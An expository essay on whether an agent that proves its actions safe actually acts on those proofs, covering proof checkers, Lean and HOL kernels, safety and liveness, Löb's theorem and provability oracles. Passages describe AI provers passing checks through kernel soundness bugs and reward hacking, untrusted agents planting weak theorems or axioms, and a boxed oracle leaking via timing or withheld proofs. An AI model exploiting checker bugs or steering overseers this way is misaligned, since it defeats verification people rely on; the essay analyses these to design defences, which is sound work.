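# Guaranteeing that an agent does what its proofs promise

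## A proof that an action is right, and the action itself

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, machine or plan meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to processors and control software. Researchers who study artificial agents have extended the idea to delegation, where one agent might let another act on its behalf, provided the other first proves that the action is acceptable. The agent that relies on the other is the *trustor* (A), and the other is the *trustee* (B). Either could be a person, a program or a machine.

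A proof is especially useful when A does not trust B, because A can check it line by line without knowing anything about B's motives or competence. But A is checking only the text of the proof. The outcome also depends on B's decision to act on it, the program that carries out that decision, and the equipment and surroundings in which the action takes effect.

Morgan Rogers raised the problem of guaranteeing that an agent acts on its proofs in comments on the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. The post discusses a thought experiment from a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which A builds B to reach some goal and programs B to prove that its actions will lead to the goal before it acts. Since this construction lets B act only on a valid proof, Rogers saw no need, within the thought experiment, to separate trusting what B says from trusting what B does. Rogers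 called securing the same thing in practice "a separate but important problem". Later in the thread, Rogers asked how someone who can guarantee that a subordinate reasons in a way they believe to be valid can also guarantee that it will "act on that reasoning in a way I approve of". Most of the thread is a dispute with Abram Demski over Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, but Rogers's question doesn't depend on who is right about the theorem.

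### A tank, a valve and a proof

For example, suppose B controls the valve that fills a water tank. The tank can hold 100 units and now holds 60. Water flows in at 5 units a minute while the valve is open, and none flows out. A wants more water in the tank and no overflow, and B sends A a proof that opening the valve for six minutes is safe.

A *formal system* is a fixed language together with axioms, which are formulas one may write down without argument, and inference rules, which permit new formulas on the strength of earlier ones. One common rule allows the step from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y". A *proof* in the system is a finite list of formulas, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and its last line is a *theorem*. The *specification* is the formal statement of what an agent or program is supposed to do. Here it is the requirement that the level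 never exceeds 100. If L(t) is the level t minutes after the valve opens, B's proof runs roughly as follows:

1. L(0) = 60, and the level rises by 5 units a minute while the valve is open. (These are axioms that describe the tank.)
2. So L(t) = 60 + 5t for every t from 0 to 6.
3. When t is at most 6, 5t is at most 30, so L(t) is at most 90.
4. The valve is shut from minute 6 onwards, so the level stays at 90, which is below 100.

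A fully formal version would be longer because each arithmetic step needs its own lines. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a given formal system. It checks only the form of the formulas and uses no knowledge of tanks. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proves correct a controller that switches a pump on and off to keep the water in a tank between a lower and an upper bound. It uses Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs and checking each step.

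A checker establishes that a proof is *valid*. The theorem is guaranteed to be true only if the system is also *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true under its intended meaning. Formulas have no meaning until someone assigns them one, for example by specifying that L stands for the level of this tank, and the axioms may then be false of the tank. Rogers gives the example of a chess-playing agent that lacks the rule for castling. It can reason without error and still reach false conclusions about a real game. One can also break soundness deliberately by reading the formal symbol for "and" as "or". The rule that derives "X" from "X and Y" could then lead from truths to falsehoods, and a checker would still pass every line.

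### How a good proof can end in an overflow

Suppose first that the proof is invalid. B wants to open the valve for ten minutes and sends a proof that uses 5 × 10 = 35 to conclude that the level will end at 95, when it would actually end at 110. A checker rejects the proof at the multiplication. An invalid proof can still have a true conclusion. If B had made a mistake in arguing for six minutes, the tank would have been fine, but A would have had no reason to think so.

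In the other cases, B's six-minute proof is flawless. In one, B then opens the valve for nine minutes, and the level reaches 60 + 45 = 105. The theorem is still true, but it concerns an action that B did not take. In another, B sends the command to close after six minutes, but the valve sticks open, so the tank is full at minute 8 and then overflows. In the last, the valve works, but the inflow is really 7 units a minute, perhaps because the pressure in the supply pipe has risen, and six minutes bring the level to 60 + 42 = 102.

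A theorem can also be true without guaranteeing the outcome A wants. "The level stays at or below 100 for the first six minutes" is true even if B never closes the valve, because the tank takes eight minutes to fill. If A wants a dry floor in the morning, A needs a theorem that covers the whole night.

For A to rely on B's proof, then, all of the following links have to hold:

1. The proof is valid.
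2. The theorem is true, and it covers what A needs.
3. B acts only on such theorems. (The *proof requirement* is the rule that an agent takes an action only when it has a valid proof that the action meets a stated condition.)
4. The program that is running is the B that somebody verified.
5. The world responds as the model describes.

Validity and truth concern what B says. The rest of the list concerns what B does and what results, and in the thought experiment that Rogers discusses, A has all of this by assumption. B is built to obey the proof requirement, and the agents have complete control and perfect information in an idealised environment, so a proof amounts to a guarantee of success. Rogers's question arises once we drop these assumptions.

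Failures in different links can look the same from the outside. If B opens the valve for nine minutes, its design may allow actions without proofs, or the design may forbid them while the machine runs some other program. In the first case A needs a better design, and in the second a way to find out what the machine has loaded. *HyPLC* (2019) illustrates why it matters which program the machine runs. It translated the controller code of a water-treatment testbed into a mathematical model, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X showed to be unsafe. The researchers corrected the model and proved the correction safe. The testbed's original code was still unsafe, and the proof became relevant to the plant only once they had compiled the corrected model back into controller code by a translation that preserves the proof.

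In Rogers's usage, a logic is sound only if its conclusions hold in the agent's environment, so an inflow of 7 units a minute would make B's reasoning unsound. It seems more useful, though, to read the theorem as a conditional: *if* the tank starts at 60 and gains 5 units a minute, and the valve closes after six minutes, then the level never exceeds 90. This can be proved mathematically and is true whatever the pump does. Whether the pump delivers 5 has to be measured with a flow meter. Published proofs tend to state such conditions openly. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) studies the requirement that a tank's water stay below an overflow level, explicitly assuming constant inflow and outflow rates.

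It is better for a controller to decide again at short intervals than to assume a fixed plan will work. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) lets a water tank's controller choose a new flow once every time interval ε. If the current level is x and the maximum is M, the controller may choose a flow of at most (M − x)/ε, so the level cannot rise above M before the next choice. With 60 units in A's tank and an interval of six minutes, the limit is 40/6, or about 6.7 units a minute, so a flow of 5 is allowed but a flow of 7 is not. This protects the tank only if the actual flow matches the one the controller chose and x is the true level.

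At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, a tank overflowed after its level gauge stuck. The official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, describes two forms of level control on Tank 912, which was filling with petrol: a gauge for the staff to watch, and an independent switch meant to shut down operations automatically if the tank overfilled. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable, according to the report's summary, quoted in Brazier's *buncefield why did it happen* (2011). The French government's accident database, ARIA, gives the sequence. Petrol had been arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour since seven in the evening. At three in the morning the gauge showed a steady level at two-thirds of capacity, although delivery continued at the same rate, and at 5:20 the tank began to overflow. About 1,280 cubic metres must have gone in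 between those times. The explosions and fire injured over 40 people and killed nobody, and according to HSE's *Buncefield response*, a page by one of the British regulators that investigated, five companies were convicted. A proof about Tank 912 that took its starting level from the gauge would have guaranteed nothing about the real tank once the gauge stuck. Likewise, if the small tank holds 75 when its gauge reads 60, B's six minutes end at 105.

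Stating a theorem that covers what A needs is also harder than the tank example suggests. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Its brakes did not work for nine seconds because the computer-controlled braking system had not detected that the plane was on the ground. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which slows a plane on the runway but is catastrophic in the air. The plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two people died. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a textbook section, reports that the inquiry found the braking software had operated according to its specification. So a theorem that the software met its specification could have been true and validly proved, and the plane would still have overrun the runway. Writing a description formally does expose some gaps. Peter Ladkin rewrote the crew operating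 manual's account of the A320's brakes in a logical notation, which helped him identify ambiguities and omissions in the manual. However, the programmers worked from a separate specification, so his findings are evidence only about the manual.

### Promises to refrain and promises to act

Suppose every link holds and B never opens the valve. B has done nothing without a proof, and the tank has not overflowed. B has kept its word if it told A only that it would never do what it has not proved safe, but not if it told A that it would fill the tank to 90. A trustor who wants the tank filled needs the second promise, because evidence that B will keep the first does not show that B will fill the tank.

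Computer science has a well-developed theory of a closely related distinction, which Leslie Lamport described in the 1970s. *Safety* properties require that some "bad thing" does not happen, and *liveness* properties require that some "good thing" eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definition of liveness that follows and a slightly modified version of Lamport's formal definition of safety. Alpern and Schneider treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

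P is a safety property if every execution outside P violates it irreversibly at some definite point. That is, if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that, for every infinite continuation β, the first i states of σ followed by β form an execution that is not in P. "The level never exceeds 100" is a safety property because once the level has exceeded 100, nothing B does afterwards can make it true that it never did.

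P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P. "B eventually opens the valve" is an example, because even after a thousand idle days B could still open it the next day. So if B makes an open-ended promise to act and does nothing, A can never tell from its observations alone that B has broken the promise, whereas if B breaks a promise to refrain, A can in principle identify the moment it happened.

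The remedy is to include a deadline in the promise. Wayne, in *safety and liveness*, observes that practical specifications have implicit timescales, since a message about meeting for brunch is no use ten days late. Wayne suggests counting extreme lateness as a liveness failure. Under the strict definitions, however, a promise with a deadline is a safety property. For example, "B opens the valve before noon" fails irremediably at noon if B has stayed idle. Because safety and liveness therefore don't correspond exactly to refraining and acting, A should ask whether B could keep a given promise by doing nothing.

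Most promises worth having combine the two kinds, as "The tank reaches 90 and never exceeds 100" does. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all executions except those in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S.

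Safety and liveness need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Let r be the number of minutes for which B still intends to keep the valve open. At the start, the level plus 5r is 60 + 30 = 90. Each minute adds 5 to the level and takes 1 from r, so the sum stays at 90. Since r cannot go below zero, the level can never exceed 90. A liveness proof needs something that cannot go on for ever. Here r counts down from 6 in whole steps, so it must reach zero, when the valve closes with the level at 90.

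But the countdown proves this only if the steps occur. A program that halts before its first step still preserves the invariant. In *Safety versus Liveness*, Lamport therefore wants an algorithm's code to state that it keeps taking steps, as well as which steps are allowed.

A rule that permits B to refrain from acting protects A only where refraining is safe, and sometimes it is not. The tank in *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* has a minimum water level as well as a maximum. If water drains from such a tank, a controller that waits for a perfect proof will eventually let the level fall too low. At Warsaw, the system withheld reverse thrust because reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, but the plane was on a wet runway, where withholding it was dangerous.

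If A is counting on the water, the requirement that B act only on proved theorems also needs its converse, since B may find no proof in time, or may find one and leave the valve alone. A needs grounds to believe that B will take the promised action, and that B's program will keep running until it has. A valve that sticks shut now counts as a failure because the level is still 60, even though it could never have caused a flood.

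## Checking a proof that comes from an untrusted agent

A's checker examines only the text of a proof, so its verdict is the same whether B wrote the proof to help A, to mislead A, or by accident.

It doesn't matter how B found the proof either. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes current AI systems for mathematics as a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidate proofs and a deductive program checks each one. Every check ends within a number of steps that we can calculate in advance. A better model finds valid proofs sooner, but it doesn't change which texts are valid proofs.

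A valid proof from B shows A that a theorem is provable, but A can't conclude from B's failure to send one that no proof exists. Kang and Kim prove a version of this for any program that generates candidates, checks them and gives up after some computable number of attempts. In a consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, such a program gives up on infinitely many sentences that do have proofs. If there were only finitely many, adding them to the program as a list of exceptions would produce an algorithm that correctly sorts every sentence into provable and unprovable. No such algorithm exists, according to undecidability results that go back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

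### A kernel of 400 lines

A now has to trust the checker instead of B. Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, are large, and any of their search procedures, libraries and editing tools may have bugs. Most of those bugs are harmless if one small component, the *kernel*, alone decides what counts as a theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, is about 400 lines of OCaml code, according to *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* by its developer, John Harrison.

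The kernel handles statements of the form Γ ⊢ p, meaning that the formula p follows from the assumptions in Γ. It has ten inference rules, and these five give the flavour:

- Any expression equals itself.
- From s = t and t = u, infer s = u.
- From "p if and only if q" and p, infer q.
- From the assumption p, infer p.
- In a theorem, replace a variable throughout by an expression of the same type.

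The other rules deal with functions, types and assumptions. HOL Light defines "and", "or", "not" and "for all" in terms of equality. It then adds three mathematical axioms, which are roughly that a function is determined by its values, that one can choose a member from any non-empty collection, and that there are infinitely many individuals.

OCaml's type system stops other code from bypassing the rules. Theorems have a special type, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. To prove the theorem L(6) = 90 about A's water tank, a program must first obtain L(6) = 60 + 30 and 60 + 30 = 90 as theorems, then pass both to the kernel's function for the second rule. The function checks that the right side of one matches the left side of the other, and returns L(6) = 90 together with the assumptions of both. B's argument for leaving the valve open for ten minutes needed 5 × 10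 = 35, which no sequence of calls can return as a theorem if the kernel is correct and the axioms are consistent. B can therefore connect any search procedure to the kernel, including an AI model, and the worst outcome should be that no theorem appears.

This design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system. *50 years of proof assistants* recounts that one of its attractions was that the computer did not have to store whole proofs, because only valid steps could produce a value of the theorem type. That suits a mathematician at her own machine better than it suits A, who receives B's work from elsewhere and needs a written proof to check. Harrison notes that one can modify such a kernel to write out each step. A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. A can then run that program on A's own machine, away from B's code.

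### Proving the kernel correct

The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A small kernel reduces the trusted base, but even a 400-line kernel can contain a mistake. Harrison reports two kinds of mistake in earlier versions of HOL, the family that HOL Light belongs to.

Some were errors in the logic. Early versions let a user define a constant by a formula that mentioned an unspecified type, even if the constant's own type did not. A user could define c as "any two members of type α are equal", which is true if α has one member and false if α is the type of truth values. Since c's type does not mention α, the system could derive that true equals false, and from that any statement.

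The other errors were in the code, usually in how it renamed variables. In HOL, two variables can share the name x if their types differ. For example, a function can take a truth value x, ignore it, and return a different x of the unspecified type α. If the kernel replaces α with the type of truth values without renaming anything, the two variables become one, and the function now returns its input.

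Harrison set out to prove in HOL Light that a detailed model of the kernel has no such errors. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two related results instead. HOL can prove that HOL minus its axiom of infinity is consistent, and HOL plus one extra axiom can prove that all of HOL is consistent.

Both proofs interpret each type as a set and show that each rule preserves truth. They differ in how large the sets must be. Without the axiom of infinity, the individuals can be a set with one member and the truth values a set with two. The functions between two finite sets form another finite set, so the entire hierarchy fits inside a single infinite set, which full HOL can prove exists. With the axiom, the individuals need an infinite set such as the natural numbers, and successive types then have sizes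 ℵ₀, 2^ℵ₀, 2^(2^ℵ₀) and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is big enough to hold them all. Harrison therefore adds an axiom that there is a size ι larger than ℵ₀ such that 2^κ is below ι whenever κ is. Standard set theory proves that such a size exists.

Harrison thought it unlikely that HOL Light had proved its own correctness only because of a bug, since nobody had ever met such a bug in any other proof. He also pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal structure. But his model left out the rules for making definitions, where one of the historical errors had been, and it simplified some features of OCaml. It also did not cover a weakness he already knew about. OCaml at the time let a program alter a piece of text after creating it, so the kernel's expressions were not fully protected.

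Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled several of these gaps in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They proved the rules sound with definitions included, and produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language whose behaviour is formally described. For each kernel function, they proved that, given suitable inputs, it finishes and returns only theorems that are true under the set-theoretic interpretation. They also replaced Harrison's added axiom with an explicit assumption about sets, attached to the theorems that need it. They did the proofs in another proof assistant, HOL4, which nobody had verified in the same way. They left the translation to machine code as a next step. Harrison concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts the compiler, the operating system or the hardware.

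### Theorems that mean less than they seem to

A perfect kernel would still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Most of the recent evidence of this problem comes from Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that many AI developers use. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 in the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and no one had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

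Definitions can make a theorem trivially true, so that its proof guarantees nothing. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose A asks B to prove that the free space in the tank, 100 − L(t), never falls below zero, and states this in natural numbers. At a level of 110 the free space is then 0, and B can prove the theorem for any use of the valve, including one that floods the building. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a related fault in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. One problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence, but under the formal definition a smaller period always existed. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

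Automatic checks for such faults raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. In 398 cases there was also mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an unsound axiom. The error rate is not simply 398 in 10,000, because several versions repeat the same problems and the checks miss faults that can only be found by understanding the mathematics. Half of the 398 cases were axioms in one collection, ProverBench. But developers use these collections to measure and compare provers, so the number is high enough to matter.

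The faults make some success rates too low and others too high. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Correcting formal statements that were too weak lowered the success rates.

When GPT-5.2, since overtaken by several newer models, checked 92 problems with existing labels for mistakes, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It did particularly badly on errors in translating the meaning of a problem. It is therefore useful for deciding what a person should read first. In *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI that was writing the proofs. One bounded the area under a curve by a rectangle, which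 fails if the curve can rise above the rectangle's top. The AI kept reporting that it could not finish the proof and proposed ever larger reorganisations of the argument. A person found the problem by constructing counterexamples. The kernel behaved correctly throughout, since it had no complete proof to accept. *AI4SLT* now advises rereading the statement when a proof persistently cannot be finished.

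None of this requires bad intent, but an agent with bad intent could easily deceive A if it also wrote the theorem, so A should write it. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) proposed that one party state the theorem, an untrusted agent supply the proof, and a tool confirm that the agent proved that exact statement. The Lean community has since released a tool called comparator, which checks proofs against a conservative set of axioms. A still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This takes much less time than reading the proof, but it requires a reader who would notice what is missing.

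### What the proof takes for granted

If B may add axioms, B can prove any formula P in Lean by declaring P an axiom and then citing it. More subtly, B can use Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, which also lets later code cite the unproved statement as a fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore want problem files to contain no axioms and no citable placeholders. Some axioms are reasonable, such as a published result that would take years to formalise, but Rute (2025) estimates that every extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

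Other shortcuts enlarge the trusted base less visibly. Lean's native_decide command settles a question by compiling and running a program. The kernel accepts the program's answer without checking it, so the trusted base grows to include the whole compiler. A bug in code unrelated to logic can then yield a false theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short proof of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. The bug was in a function that extracts parts of text strings, not in the kernel. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method.

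### Bugs in the checker

A *soundness bug* in a kernel allows proofs of false statements. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaborative project that used Lean, gives the practical test, which is whether somebody can use the bug to obtain a certified proof of the proposition False, from which every other statement follows. Proving False from contradictory assumptions doesn't count, since a correct kernel allows that.

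Provers have already benefited from errors in checking. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success even though the kernel had never approved the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, to this bug. This could have happened without anyone instructing the prover to cheat, because developers train such systems by rewarding proofs that pass, and a text that passes because of a bug gets the same reward as a real proof.

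On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the kernel itself that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have more direct ways to cheat. Users of comparator were safe, according to the same source.

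Three days later Ramana Kumar, the first author of the HOL verification, published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Lean detected no gaps in the disproof, but it was wrong. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. When one data type occurs inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type and checks that. A parameter that the definition never used dropped out of the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what was supplied for it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges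 that comparator gave no protection this time.

The usual defence against a faulty checker is a second one, written independently. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean checker. Nanoda inspected the expression that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof used an expression that this bug let through. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

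De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each. That seems right but incomplete. Harrison's reassurance about HOL Light relies on bugs being accidental, and so unlikely to affect the particular proof one cares about. An agent that searches for bugs can exploit one in that very proof, and can look for a combination that defeats both checkers. B's motives therefore affect how likely an invalid proof is to be accepted, though not whether a proof is valid.

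The same kind of search also helps defenders. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, reports extra defensive checks and fixes for three kernel soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too, but people can now find such bugs more quickly. As recently as December 2025, Rute called AI exploitation of Lean's quirks rare.

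### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI published a catalogue of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly four thousand problems. The press reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and by 9 October OpenAI itself put the number of manuscripts at 719, according to Kang and Kim. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could have issues.

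If a result has no formal proof, a mathematician must read the argument as she would any other paper, and the success of neighbouring results in Lean is little evidence that this one is correct. If the result is formalised, she can run the checker herself, but she still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript and look at the axioms and the version of Lean. OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations lists its own review status as unchecked.

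The most striking entry in the catalogue concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros of interest on the line where the real part is 1/2. The catalogue contains Lean declarations for a weaker claim, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This would still be a spectacular result, and OpenAI lists it as one of two exceptions to its fixed procedure for producing the manuscripts. If the Lean proof is genuine, the exception doesn't matter, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But the existence of a Lean file is only a reason to look closely at the claim until somebody has examined the statement, the axioms and the checker.

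As for the problems on which the model produced nothing, its failure doesn't show that they have no solution.

### A machine that outputs only proofs

One proposal for using a powerful but untrusted AI system is to let it output only proofs. In a strict version, often called a provability oracle, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics. The system's text goes straight to a checker, and no human reads it. The checker prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The operators control when the digit appears, since the system could use a delay to send a message. Afterwards they destroy the checker and everything the system sent it.

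This removes most of the ways the system could influence people. It can't argue, flatter or slip instructions into an answer, and if the checker is correct, a 1 means that the theorem is provable. The checker's correctness has mattered more since July 2026, because here the author of the proof might be far better at finding bugs than the people who wrote the checker.

A 0 is less informative, because the system may have found no proof or may have found one and withheld it. If the operators ask many questions and act on the answers, the system can therefore influence them by choosing which true statements they learn. This influence is narrow, but a checker cannot remove it, because a checker can examine only the proofs it receives.

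The larger difficulty is finding a use for the digit. Learning that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would delight mathematicians, but it wouldn't make anyone safer from other AI systems. In research on how to build trustworthy agents, the hard part is usually working out which theorem would be worth proving. One could let the system suggest theorems, or designs for new machines together with proofs about them. But the system could then send much more information to the people outside, and a design could satisfy its theorem while containing a flaw that the theorem doesn't cover.

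Suppose A nevertheless finds a theorem worth proving, namely that a certain control program P keeps the level of the modelled tank at or below 100, and the oracle prints 1. A now knows this about P, but the theorem is of no use until someone installs P and connects it to the valve. The oracle was safe to consult because it could only submit proofs. That reason doesn't apply to P, which will open and close the valve.

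## Requiring a proof before every action

A system that only submits proofs can't open a valve, so if A wants B to run the tank, B has to be able to act. The obvious precaution is the proof requirement, under which B must have a proof before each action.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) presents a thought experiment in which an agent, A, is deciding whether to build another agent, B, to pursue a goal G. Both agents reason in the same formal system, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. B performs an action b only if T proves "b leads to G". B may be an improved version of A, and may build a successor of its own. "Tiling" refers to such a chain, in which each agent approves the building of another agent like itself.

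A doesn't know which action B will choose. If A could work that out, B would hardly be an improvement. A can establish from B's design that B's motors move only when a valid proof reaches them. Because A can't list those movements in advance, its reasoning has to cover every action that B might find a proof for.

### What A has to prove before building B

A follows the same requirement, so A may build B only if T proves that building B leads to G. The natural argument has five lines:

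1. If A builds B, then B performs some action b.
2. B performs an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
3. So T proves "b leads to G".
4. So b leads to G.
5. B performs b, so G comes about.

The proof requirement doesn't supply line 1, which is a promise to act. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests two ways to secure it. B might have a slow but certain method to fall back on while it looks for a faster one, or A could define G so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as acceptable. Line 2 describes B's design, line 3 applies that description to b, and line 5 is simple logic.

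In line 4, A goes from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. To do this, A needs the statement "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". This is a *reflection principle*, a statement of the form "if a given sentence is provable, then it is true". A doesn't know which action B will choose, so A needs such a principle for every action open to B.

Anyone who uses T presumably thinks that its theorems are true, but A needs the reflection principle as a theorem of T. Suppose one of B's options is to open the valve for nine minutes, which overfills the tank. T can prove by arithmetic that this action does not lead to G. The reflection principle for the action then amounts to the claim that T has no proof that the action leads to G. If T proved that claim, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent. So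 A can prove in T that nine minutes is too long, but not that B will never find a proof that nine minutes is fine.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved the general result in 1955: if T proves "if X is provable, then X", then T already proves X. The proof is short. Write □X for "T proves X", and read the arrow in X → Y as "if X, then Y". Since one can encode texts as numbers, □X is itself a formula of T. It obeys three conditions:

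- If T proves X, then T proves □X. (Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce it.)
- T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). (Someone who has proofs of "if X, then Y" and of X can join them into a proof of Y.)
- T proves □X → □□X. (This is the first condition, proved inside T.)

A standard technique of Gödel's also provides, for any X, a sentence K such that T proves K is equivalent to □K → X. In words, K means "if K is provable, then X". Now suppose T proves □X → X.

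1. By the choice of K, T proves K → (□K → X).
2. The first condition puts a □ in front of that whole formula, and two uses of the second condition turn the result into □K → (□□K → □X).
3. The third condition gives □K → □□K, so T proves □K → □X.
4. T proves □X → X by assumption, so T proves □K → X.
5. But □K → X is equivalent to K, so T proves K.
6. By the first condition, T proves □K.
7. From □K and □K → X, T proves X.

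If X is "0 = 1", then □X → X means that T is consistent, and by the theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is thus a special case.

A can therefore take the reflection step for a given action only if A can already prove that the action leads to G. A can easily prove this for a six-minute opening, but then A doesn't need B. If T proved the reflection principle for every action available to B, T would also prove that every one of those actions leads to G. B could then overfill the tank while having a valid proof that doing so leads to G.

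*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* presents the argument by assuming that B might output any formula, an assumption that Rogers, its author, finds too pessimistic. But narrowing the output to sentences of the form "b leads to G" doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately.

The proof requirement also makes B pass over any action that is safe but that T cannot prove safe. This problem is separate from A's inability to rule out a proof that an unsafe action is safe, although people sometimes confuse the two. Even if T could prove the safety of every safe action, A would still be unable to rule out such a proof.

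A could reason in a stronger system than B's, such as T plus the axiom that T's theorems are true. A could then approve B, but if B had to justify its own successor in the same way, that successor would need a weaker system than B's, and each later successor would need a weaker one still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff construct technical ways to avoid this, but these make the agents' beliefs look somewhat less natural.

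### A proof that A has already seen

All of this concerns proofs that A has not seen. If B gives A a complete proof that b leads to G, A can follow it line by line and prove "b leads to G" itself, without assuming that provable sentences are true.

For any particular text p, T proves "if p is a proof of X, then X". If p is a proof of X, then T proves X, and the conditional follows. If p is not a proof of X, T can prove that by a finite check, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. But T can't prove the general statement that X holds if some text is a proof of X, unless it already proves X. Accepting a proof already in hand requires only the statement about that particular proof, while approving B in advance requires the general one.

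Demski makes the same distinction in his exchange with Rogers. He says that an agent that could simulate its future self in detail would find no step to reject, and that Löb's theorem only prevents it from trusting reasoning it hasn't foreseen. But a trustor usually delegates because it can't foresee that reasoning.

### Where to put the check

A designer who wants a proof before every action can put the check in B, with A, or at the point where a machine accepts a new program. The choice determines what has to be trustworthy and whether A needs the reflection step.

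The thought experiment builds this requirement into B. In practice, B could consist of a search program that proposes a command and a proof, and a small gate between that program and the valve. The gate writes the sentence "this command leads to G", runs a proof checker on the proof, and passes the command to the valve only if the checker accepts. The gate must write the sentence itself, because otherwise the search program could submit a nine-minute command with a valid proof about a six-minute one. The command must also stay the same between the check and the valve, and the valve must accept commands only from the gate.

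If all that holds, A has to trust the gate, the checker and the wiring, but not the search program. B can act quickly and far from A. But A approves the machine before the machine has found any proofs, so A can't justify building it if A may act only on proofs in T.

A could instead keep control of the valve. B sends plans with proofs attached, and A checks each proof and carries out the plan itself. Whether B would have kept its word no longer matters, because B never acts. A also avoids the reflection step, because it has each proof before it acts.

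The drawback is that A delegates much less. A has to be present for every decision, have enough time to check the proof, and have the equipment to carry out the plan. If the tank will overflow in eight minutes, a proof that takes an hour to check is no use. A also can't switch B on and leave, or let B set up further agents that act without supervision. B becomes an adviser, though its abilities are still useful because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one.

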